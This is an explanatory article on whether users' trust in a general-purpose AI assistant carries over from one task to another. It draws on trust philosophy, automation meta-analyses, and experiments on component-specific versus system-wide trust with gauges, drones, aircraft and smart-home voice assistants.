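# Does trust in an AI assistant carry over from one task to another?

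## What does it mean for trust to carry over between tasks?

A general-purpose assistant is a single AI system, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for many unrelated kinds of task. A user can ask it to correct a paragraph, write a program or explain a blood test, all through the same interface, and it may do some of these far better than others. Carryover is the effect that a user's experience with an assistant on one task has on what they expect of it on another.

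A student has an AI assistant fix the grammar of her essays. She knows the language well, reads every correction and finds nearly all of them right. Then she asks it to plan five days in a city she has never visited and, some weeks later, whether she owes tax on her scholarship. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) opens with a similar student, who goes straight from grammar to travel. The tax question adds a difficulty. She can check a comma immediately, and she will find out that a museum is closed when she gets there, but she may not learn that the tax answer was wrong until the tax office writes to her a year later. Until then, she has to judge that answer mostly by her experience with commas and itineraries.

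### Trusting a system to do a particular thing

The political scientist Russell Hardin wrote that trust is generally "a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts his formula and adds that people rarely, if ever, trust anyone completely. Trusting someone requires some optimism about their competence in at least one area, but not in the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example that you might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. With an assistant, A is the student, B is the assistant and X is one kind of request.

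Asking people whether they trust an assistant without naming the task loses information. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point about opinion polls in her BBC Reith Lectures. She might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with a current account but not her life savings. If a pollster asks only whether she trusts doctors or banks, she can't express these differences, so respondents "average" their judgements (O'Neill, 2002, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*). Questionnaires that ask for one overall rating of an assistant can lead people to do the same.

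An assistant's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular task. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it is right on 95% of grammar requests, 80% of travel requests and 50% of tax questions. The plain average is 75%, which is 20 points too low for grammar and 25 points too high for tax. The student's own record with the assistant is an even worse guide to tax, because she mostly asks about grammar. If 18 of her 20 requests concern grammar, one travel and one tax, she can expect about 92% of the answers to be right. That is accurate for her requests as a whole, but 42 points too high for the tax question.

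Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a similar structure from machine learning. They argue that trust in an AI is always trust that some "contract" will hold, meaning a particular behaviour that the user counts on, and that anyone who discusses trust has to state the contract. Their example is a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time. Such a model can still be useful if an explanation shows the user which kinds of case it tends to get right. She can then rely on it for those cases and ignore it elsewhere, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. For an assistant, users could get this information from a capability profile (its reliability listed task by task), but not from an average.

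Some philosophers don't treat the three-part form as basic. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship, and hardly anyone would analyse love as loving someone for a particular thing. Defenders of the three-part form can reply that trust is unlike love, or follow Katherine Hawley in saying that general trust is reliance on someone to meet whatever commitments they have. This dispute is about trust between people, but it has some bearing on trust in an assistant. If general trust can come first, the student may trust the assistant as a whole before she has any view of how well it handles tax law, and carryover is then normal rather than a mistake. When she decides what to put on the tax form, though, only the assistant's reliability about tax is relevant.

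### Trust, belief and reliance

Most research on automation takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, process controllers and similar systems. Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is accepting an answer, checking it, handing over a task or doing the job alone. A belief about accuracy is narrower than trust. It is an estimate, such as "right on eight travel questions in ten". Biswas and colleagues chose to study these beliefs because a researcher can compare a number with what the evidence warrants.

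Lee and See connect the terms in a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The student believes that the assistant gets most itineraries right, feels comfortable letting it plan the trip, intends to do so, and then gives it the task.

Whether a person uses an assistant for a task depends on more than trust. She may trust the assistant's prose but write the essay herself because she is surer of her own. She may think well of its travel planning but buy a guidebook because that is quicker than typing out her budget, diet and train times. Or she may have no faith in its tax advice but use it anyway because it is midnight and her return is due in the morning. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight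 graduate students in computer science, one of whom described something close to this last case. The student called AI terrible at maths but explained: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The group also trusted human teaching staff more than AI but consulted them less, often for fear of looking foolish. These interviews show that people sometimes rely more on the source they trust less, though eight are too few to establish how common this is.

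People can also trust a system before they have assessed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that trust in chatbots owes a good deal to fluent language and to the halo effect, the habit of inferring competence from some other pleasing trait. If they are right, trust could easily carry over between tasks, because an assistant writes as smoothly about tax as about commas, and someone who trusts it for its prose has no reason to change their mind when the subject changes.

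All this limits what an observer can conclude from behaviour. O'Neill remarks that people's actions are poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative. Chat logs are also limited evidence because they record what users say next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges of its own material. A log in which the student goes from grammar to tax shows that her use of the assistant spread, but not that her trust did, since she may have phoned the tax office afterwards to check the answer.

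Philosophers often reserve "trust" for relationships in which one party can betray the other, and use "reliance" for any dependence, including on a chair or the weather. Many would say that the student relies on her assistant but does not trust it. The human-factors sense of "trust" is closer to what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which means depending on something and believing it will do its job. This kind of trust can end in disappointment but not in betrayal.

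### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust in the literature. They sort the definitions by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions. Much of the work, though, builds on three properties that Lee and See set out.

*Calibration* is how closely a user's trust in a system matches what the system can do. If the assistant gets seven out of ten itineraries right and the student acts as though it gets nine right, she overtrusts it. If she expects only four, she trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust. They link overtrust to misuse, where people rely on a system inappropriately, and distrust to disuse, where people reject help that would have been useful.

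*Resolution* is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. If the assistant is again 95%, 80% and 50% reliable on the three tasks, and the student expects 77%, 75% and 73%, her average is exactly right. But her expectations differ by only 4 points where its reliability differs by 45, so she will trust the tax answer almost as much as the comma. A user can look well calibrated overall and still misjudge nearly every task.

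*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional and the second temporal. When functional specificity is high, a person judges each function, sub-function and mode separately. The student might trust the assistant's walking routes but doubt its opening hours, and doubt them less when web search is on. If her trust has low functional specificity, she applies one opinion of the assistant to everything it does. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the assistant over time. If an update on Monday makes the assistant worse at handling dates and a repair follows on Thursday, a student whose trust has high temporal specificity checks her itinerary with extra care for those three days. With low temporal specificity, she carries on as before because her opinion depends on the assistant's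 long-run record.

Trust carries over from one request to the next when its functional specificity is low. High specificity makes trust more likely to match the assistant's ability on each task, but does not guarantee it. The student could form a separate opinion of the assistant's tax answers and still be wrong about them.

Researchers have since applied the same three terms to assistants that help write software. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), for example, describes specificity as how granular trust is. The terms are somewhat harder to apply to chatbots than to autopilots, however. Gulati and Oliver observe that operators of industrial automation typically know its scope and limits, partly through formal training. An autopilot also has named modes, whereas a chatbot has only a text box, so the user must decide for herself where one function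 stops and the next begins. Her trust can be only as specific as the divisions she thinks to draw. With the scholarship question, for instance, she has to decide whether it is a matter of law, of arithmetic, or of reading a government web page correctly.

### Prior and posterior beliefs

A prior belief is what the student expects of the assistant before she sees a piece of evidence, and a posterior belief is what she expects afterwards. Bayes' rule is the method for updating the prior to get the posterior. Evidence should shift her belief towards whichever possibility made that evidence more likely, and the shift should be smaller when her prior is based on more evidence.

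Biswas and colleagues describe a common way to put numbers on this, which treats a prior as a set of imagined past results. Suppose the student comes to travel planning as if she had already seen six good answers and four bad ones, so she expects 60% to be good. Five good answers in a row make it 11 out of 15, or 73%. Someone who starts as if she had seen 60 good answers and 40 bad ones also expects 60%, but the same five answers bring her only to 65 out of 105, or about 62%. The two priors start at the same level, but the second changes less because it rests on more imagined results.

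Carryover appears when one task ends and another begins. The student's posterior for grammar is, say, 95%. Her prior for travel is also 95% if she carries everything over, but if she starts afresh, it is whatever it would have been without the grammar task. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between these two extremes.

Some people expect a lot of any machine, so a high prior for travel does not by itself prove carryover. Testing for it requires comparing users who are alike except for what happened on the first task. If one group finishes grammar expecting 95% and another expecting 55%, and they begin travel at 80% and 60%, the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 20, so half of it has carried over. Biswas and colleagues look for such a link by having people work through three tasks in sequence with one simulated assistant. They treat a full reset between tasks as rational, but that is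 open to question, because if assistants that do well on one task tend to do well on another, some carryover is good inference.

### Positive and negative carryover

Positive carryover raises expectations on the next task, and negative carryover lowers them. Whether the user ends up with too much or too little trust also depends on the user's starting expectation and on how good the assistant is at the new task. In these invented cases, the user would have expected 60% on the new task without any carryover.

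| Carryover | Expectation after it | True reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 50% | Too much trust; the error grows from 10 points to 30 |
| Positive | 80% | 95% | Too little trust; the error shrinks from 35 points to 15 |
| Negative | 40% | 95% | Too little trust; the error grows from 35 points to 55 |
| Negative | 40% | 20% | Too much trust; the error shrinks from 40 points to 20 |

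So carryover can improve a user's judgement or spoil it, in either direction.

Trust can also carry over from one system to another. A student whose chatbot botches her itinerary may trust that chatbot less for tax advice, or she may trust chatbots in general less. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) study the second reaction in *Algorithmic Transference*, their term for when people learn that one algorithm has failed and expect more failure from another. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ask whether one AI's bad conduct lowers people's moral judgement of AIs in general.

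Research on how trust carries over between different AI systems is relevant to carryover within one assistant, but it can't replace research on a single assistant, because users have different grounds for expecting similar performance. When one model corrects a user's grammar and answers her tax question, the two answers share a maker, a training process and many of the same weaknesses. Two unrelated systems may share little beyond the label "AI". Users can still make the same kinds of error in both cases. A good experience with one company's chatbot can make a user careless with a worse one, and a bad experience can put her off a better one.

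Too little trust and too much trust also differ in how easily experience corrects them. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, and so learn little about what it can do. A student who gives up on the assistant's tax advice because of a bad itinerary will never see it get a tax question right. If she trusts it too much, she at least keeps asking and getting evidence of how well it answers. But Lee and See add that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The student would notice mistakes in grammar anyway, but she might not learn of a tax mistake until the tax office writes to her.

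## What did studies of single-purpose automation establish, and what could they not test?

Most experiments on trust in automation used machines with one job. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 such studies from 2002 to 2013. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) reprints a breakdown of the systems they used: 31 studies used combat identification aids, 24 used fault monitors, and 11 used detectors of weapons in luggage.

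Older studies of single-purpose automation provide a good deal of evidence about why people trust a machine at all, but they rarely gave participants a reason to trust the same machine for one job and doubt it for another. A luggage scanner, for example, only looks for weapons, so trusting the scanner is almost the same as trusting it to find weapons, though it may be better at finding guns than knives. A student whose AI assistant corrects her commas and answers her tax questions could reasonably trust it with one task and not the other.

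### How much reliability matters

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies of robots from 1996 to 2010. It averaged correlations from 10 of them and experimental comparisons from 11. It left out decision aids on the grounds that robots move about and act on the world. The robot's performance, including its reliability and false alarms, correlated with trust at 0.34. The robot's other attributes, such as its personality or likeness to a human, correlated with trust at 0.03, and the characteristics of the human at 0.09.

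Hancock and colleagues warned that the weak result for human characteristics might only reflect a shortage of studies. Ten years later, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) found significant influences in all three of its categories: the human, the robot and the context.

Some of the same researchers extended the method to other machines. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covers automation of all kinds. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) drew on 65 articles about chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. They found that reliability predicted trust in AI, but so did some factors unrelated to how well the AI performs. Yu (2025) conducted the largest of these reviews in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooling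 592 effect sizes from 104 articles.

| Meta-analysis | Systems | Studies | Correlation with trust | Effect in experiments or group comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Robots | 10 correlational, 11 experimental | 0.34 for performance | d = 0.71 for performance |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* | Automation | 16 correlational, 30 with group comparisons | 0.41 for all features of the automation | g = 0.53 for all features of the automation |
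| Yu | AI | 120 of both kinds | 0.36 for performance | r = 0.15 for performance |

Both d and g express the difference in average trust between two groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread. For groups of equal size, a d of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The experimental result for robots is therefore roughly twice Yu's for AI, but it comes from only two studies. Yu also defines performance broadly, to include ease of use and whether people expect the AI to help them.

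Yu's two figures for performance differ a lot, and the smaller one is probably the better guide to cause and effect. In correlational studies, people often rate both how well an AI performs and how much they trust it, and those who like it may score it highly on both. In an experiment, the researcher decides how well the AI performs, though a short experiment may not give people enough time to notice. Even a correlation of 0.41 would mean that performance accounts for only about 17% of the variation in trust.

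### How researchers build a pooled effect

In an invented example, one team gives 50 people luggage scanners of varying accuracy and finds a correlation of 0.50 between accuracy and trust. A second team gives 100 people route planners and finds a correlation of 0.30. A third gives 50 people collision alarms and finds 0.10. The average correlation, weighted by number of participants, is (50 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.10) / 200, or 0.30.

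Real meta-analyses are more elaborate. Yu, for instance, corrects for imprecise questionnaires and allows the true effect to differ between studies. She gets an average effect of 0.24 for performance across correlational and experimental work, and estimates that 80% of the true effects lie between −0.09 and 0.56. So better performance hardly raises trust in some settings and raises it a great deal in others.

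In the invented example, every correlation compares people who had a better device with people who had a worse one. Nobody used one device for two jobs. More studies like these would make the 0.30 more precise, but it would still describe differences between devices.

The trust scores have a similar limit. Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots measured trust almost exclusively by asking people once, after a specific interaction. A single score can't show how a person's trust changed as they worked, or whether they would have given a different score for a different task. Hancock and colleagues also listed task type among the subjects that lacked research.

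### Why a strong link across systems can hide poor judgement of tasks

Imagine four general-purpose assistants, each with its own users, who ask it about both grammar and tax. The users know roughly how often their assistant is right on average, and they trust it to that degree whatever they ask.

| Assistant | Right on grammar | Right on tax | Average | Users expect on grammar | Users expect on tax |
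|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 35% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who studies only grammar will find a correlation of 1 between how good assistants are at grammar and how much people trust them. A researcher who studies only tax will also find a correlation of 1, as will one who pools the two studies. Yet none of these users can tell which tasks their assistant does better. Assistant D is four times as likely to be right about grammar as about tax, but its users expect it to be equally accurate on both.

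This happens because the assistants in the table that are better at grammar are also better at tax, so trust that follows average skill also follows skill at each task. If skill at grammar and skill at tax were unrelated, the correlations for the separate tasks would be lower, but they would still come from comparing one assistant with another.

Conversely, users might distinguish between tasks but not between assistants. Suppose that users of all four assistants expected 90% on grammar and 40% on tax. Their expectations would not correlate with differences between the assistants, so a meta-analysis would suggest that reliability doesn't matter to them, even though they would know to be more careful with tax. To find out whether people can distinguish between tasks, a researcher has to ask the same users about the same assistant on at least two tasks that it does unequally well.

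Yu does report tiny effects for the task itself: 0.04 for complexity, 0.03 for risk and 0.00 for uncertainty. The average effect of risk differed by setting, at 0.59 in studies done offline and 0.02 in studies done online. But even a precise figure for risk would only show whether people trust AI more or less when more is at stake. It would show little about whether users know the AI's strengths, because the risk of a task doesn't determine how hard it is for the AI.

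### Does trust depend on the domain?

Pak and colleagues came closer to the question by asking whether people trust technology more in some areas than in others. Their 146 participants were cadets at the US Military Academy, university students, and older adults with an average age of about 70. Each person read 16 short stories about devices in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The device worked in half of the stories and failed in the rest. The researchers also varied whether the device only gave information or made a decision or took action itself. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the technology.

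The students gave average ratings of 5.1 for consumer electronics and 5.0 for transport, but only 4.1 for banking and 4.0 for health. The older adults' ratings differed more between domains, with 6.3 for transport and 3.8 for health. The cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between domains overall, but within health they gave 6.2 to devices that supplied information and only 2.7 to devices that acted on their own.

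It's not clear why the domains differed. Familiarity might explain the high ratings for consumer electronics, but people trusted banking technology less than transport technology, even though earlier survey data suggested they knew it better. Danger alone doesn't seem to explain the low ratings for health, since a failure in a car can also kill. Pak and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the newer transport devices because they didn't understand the devices' limits.

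I find another comparison in the data more useful for thinking about assistants.

The older adults trusted transport devices 2.5 points more than health devices, but they trusted devices that failed (4.9) almost as much as devices that worked (5.0). The students rated failing devices 3.5 and working ones 5.6. In Lee and See's terms, the older adults' trust was specific to a domain but had almost no resolution for performance. Similarly, a user who expects different things of an AI assistant on travel and on tax may have had those expectations before using it, rather than learning them from its answers.

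Every combination of domain, reliability and type of automation in the study used a different device, so the low ratings for health may partly be a reaction to pacemakers and insulin pumps in particular. The 16 stories also concerned separate products, so the study couldn't test whether a product's failure at one job would lower trust in it for other jobs.

Later work is consistent with Pak and colleagues' findings on health but not on transport. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports that earlier studies consistently found more confidence in AI for computational or low-stakes tasks, and more scepticism in healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous transport. The difference on transport may be due to the technology, since a blind-spot alert requires much less trust from a driver than a self-driving car does.

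### Meta-analyses in the age of language models

Yu's search ended in April 2023, before there was much research on generative AI. Newer meta-analyses cover chatbots based on language models, but many measure something other than trust. *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies what leads people to start using ChatGPT. One of the studies it draws on found that perceived usefulness had no direct effect on people's intention to adopt ChatGPT, while another found a strong positive effect. Adoption is also a poor measure of trust in ChatGPT for a particular task, because the student could use it every day for her essays and never use it for her tax return.

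*From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang, also studies acceptance, using 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, and counts capability among the AI characteristics that matter for acceptance. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), found across 40 studies that perceived usefulness influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of trust in chatbots, found that perceived usefulness had a stronger effect on trust in Western cultures, while a chatbot's human likeness had a stronger effect in Eastern ones.

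There is also evidence that a single average for "AI" hides a lot of variation. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and finds that consumers are mildly averse to AI (average d = −0.21). It argues that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers defined and measured trust inconsistently, which makes their results harder to pool.

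### What carries over to a general-purpose assistant

The link between performance and trust very probably holds for assistants, at least where users can see the performance. If the student catches the assistant making mistakes with commas, she will probably trust it less with commas. The link could be much weaker for tax, where mistakes take so long to discover. An assistant's manner will probably also affect trust without any change in its accuracy, as human likeness did in the research on AI.

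The sizes of the effects are less likely to transfer. According to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), the factors Kaplan and colleagues examined predicted trust less well for chatbots than for the other kinds of AI. Those chatbots also predate ChatGPT, so the figures for today's assistants could be higher or lower. Effects may also be smaller on what people do than on what they say. Yu found a correlation of 0.28 between performance and trust when researchers measured trust as an attitude, but 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour.

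We most need new evidence on how users interpret a failure. When a luggage scanner misses a knife, its user can only conclude that the scanner is worse than she thought. When an assistant gets a tax question wrong, the user might conclude that it is bad at tax, bad at anything involving rules and sums, or bad in general, and each conclusion would lead her to check different answers next time. Testing this requires a system with at least two functions, where one can fail while the other keeps working. Researchers had built such systems well before chatbots, for experiments that gave one operator several automated aids at once.

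## Do people judge several automated functions separately or as one system?

When one of several automated functions fails, the person supervising them may lose trust only in that function, because she judges each by its own record. This is called component-specific trust. If she instead treats the functions as one unit, the fault lowers her trust in all of them, which is called system-wide trust. The earliest experiments found mostly component-specific trust and later ones mostly system-wide trust, and the reasons for the change are still unclear.

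### The milk plant

John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which the operator could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. According to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), Lee and Moray's 1992 and 1994 studies showed that trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

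Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with such a plant. A fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it happened. Lee used operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases to predict how much they would use the three controllers. His model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so someone who distinguished between the controllers could still tend to favour or avoid automation as a whole.

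*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a simulated plant in which operators' distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component. For instance, an operator who sees a pump's display give a wrong reading may start to doubt the pump's control too. The distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

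In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant, tested 12 male students on it and later repeated the work with engineering students. The results contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops over time. Faults also had fairly small effects on trust. If a fault has only a small effect on trust in the faulty part, any effect on trust in neighbouring parts would be hard to detect with a dozen people.

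### One bad gauge among good ones

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found instead that participants judged independent components as one system. The 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability and applied it to both.

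*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes Keller and Rice's journal article on the same question, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. The article had two obvious limitations: the sample was small and came from a single university, and there were only two gauges, so one bad aid made up half the system. It is hardly surprising that people lose some trust in a system when half of it is faulty.

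Later experiments therefore made the bad aid a smaller part of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, only one of which had an imperfect aid, and dropped the second task so that people could focus on the gauges, but the distrust still spread. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

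Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. Seven aids were always right, and one was right 70% of the time. For some participants the unreliable aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real faults. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids. False alarms had the larger effect, both when an aid gave a warning and when it gave none.

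One unreliable function lowers people's trust in reliable ones, usually by less than it lowers trust in itself. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Lopez and colleagues list its harms as slower responses, worse performance and extra checking. In a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), people who based their trust on the system as a whole did worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones.

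The name draws attention to the good functions, but people who judge the system as a whole also trust the bad one too much. The table shows what happens when one aid is 70% reliable, the rest are perfect, and a user trusts each aid as if its reliability were the average of the set.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Shortfall in trust for each perfect aid | Excess trust in the faulty aid |
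|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

If people simply averaged their trust across a system with one bad aid, adding more good aids would reduce the bad aid's effect on trust in the others and raise trust in the bad aid itself. Because a general-purpose assistant has so many uses, the main danger of such averaging would be that people trust it too much on tasks it does poorly.

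People don't seem to simply average accuracy across functions, though. In the experiment by Tunstall and colleagues, the bad aid was 70% reliable whichever kind of error it made, so a user who averaged accuracy would have reacted equally to both. False alarms spread more distrust, perhaps because they are harder to ignore. If so, an assistant's most conspicuous errors could affect trust in its other functions more than its most frequent errors do.

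### Feedback, colours and wing shapes

Information about performance could help people tell which component is failing, but it may not stop them from trusting the others less. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) tested this with four simulated drones that classified targets as enemy or friendly. People who had this information and one inaccurate drone rated the other three as less trustworthy, though those three were right every time. They also checked the drones' judgements more often, spent longer on each check and made more mistakes.

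*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment with this design more fully. Shaw assigned 161 students to four groups. In two groups all four drones were perfectly accurate, and in the other two, one drone was only 70% accurate. One group of each kind learned the drones' accuracy in advance and got feedback after every response, while the others got neither. Participants could look at a photograph of each target for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or simply accept the drone's verdict.

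Without information, participants who had a bad drone trusted and checked all four drones about equally. With it, they rated the bad drone well below the others, which is closer to component-specific trust. But the bad drone still lowered trust in the others, and the information improved participants' accuracy only a little.

Shaw suggests that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the components really are different. If four drones of the same model come from the same factory and one keeps misidentifying trucks, it is reasonable to doubt the other three as well. That reasoning is less convincing for students who had been told each drone's accuracy. They may not have fully believed the figures, or may have found it too much effort to keep four separate standards while drones kept arriving at new targets.

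Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018) in which half the participants worked with four similar-looking drones and half with drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups showed system-wide trust, as measured by trust ratings and willingness to follow the drones' advice. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each drone as just another drone.

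Experienced users may be better at judging automated systems separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 active and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, and in four of the scenarios one drone was unreliable. The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no detectable difference.

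With 13 pilots, a modest drop in trust in the other drones when one was faulty could easily have gone undetected, and Lyons himself warned against relying on one small study. The task may also have encouraged the pilots to judge each drone separately, because they had to report any drone that behaved oddly and choose one for a strike. The students could complete the experiment without forming a view of each drone.

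In some systems, judging the whole by its parts makes more sense. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, studied robot swarms, whose members adjust to their nearest neighbours. The more members failed, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers allowed for how many targets it had found. Because the robots respond to one another, a failing member can be a reason to expect trouble from its neighbours. But the number of targets found already reflected some of that trouble, and people's willingness to rely on the swarm fell by more than that number explained.

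### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Passengers know much less than operators about how the parts of a machine are connected. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screen. They trusted all five less than did people who imagined an uneventful flight. In most cases, trust in the other devices was down nearly as much as trust in the masks.

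Rice and colleagues repeated the plane survey with 94 Americans, then ran a second version with 120. In the second version, a rental car's low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. The car's other devices were its cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Reading about the fault accounted for 37% of the variation between people in average trust across the five devices on the plane, and 33% in the car. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice described a similar mask failure to 392 people in the United States and India and found that distrust spread beyond the machines to the crew.

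These effects are large, but they come from imagined events. A participant who reads about one fault and then has to give five trust ratings may guess what the researchers are studying. Passengers also have some reason to trust the landing gear less after a fault in the masks, since one maintenance department may look after both and passengers have no other evidence about the landing gear. The operators in the gauge experiments had watched the other aids get everything right, so their loss of trust in those aids is harder to justify.

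To find out why distrust spreads more in some people than in others, Rice and colleagues tested a dozen or so possible predictors, including age, gender, education, fear of flying and knowledge of automation. The only useful predictor was how negative people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21% of the variation in lost trust for the intact devices on the plane and 18% for those in the car. However, people answered that question after reading about the fault, which may have affected their answers.

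How closely related the devices seem could also matter. Winter and colleagues conclude that people see the parts of an aircraft as one system even when they are logically independent, and in Muir and Moray's study, operators' distrust spread within a component but not between components. But Rice and colleagues did not ask participants how related the devices seemed, so their surveys can't show whether people who see a closer link between the masks and the autopilot lose more trust in the autopilot.

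### Four rooms, with one voice or four

Lopez and colleagues studied the question in a simulated home, and their experiment is the closest of these to everyday use of an AI assistant. They analysed data from 82 students, with an average age of 19, who used a simulated phone app to control the lights in four rooms. In each trial, students had to set every room to a given brightness, and they could move the sliders themselves or ask a voice assistant to do it.

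Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant in each room, each with its own name and synthetic female voice. The researchers hoped that separate voices would make people regard the components as different agents, which separate wing shapes had not done.

In the first 12 trials, the assistants made no mistakes. In the next 48, the living-room lights went wrong 40% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms always worked correctly. When an assistant failed, it announced that it could not adjust the lights correctly. After each block, students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings before and after the living-room lights became unreliable.

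| Room | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Share of trials automated, one voice | Share of trials automated, four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the three good rooms rose, the reverse of the pull-down effect. That doesn't fit the usual definition of system-wide trust, in which one fault lowers trust in everything.

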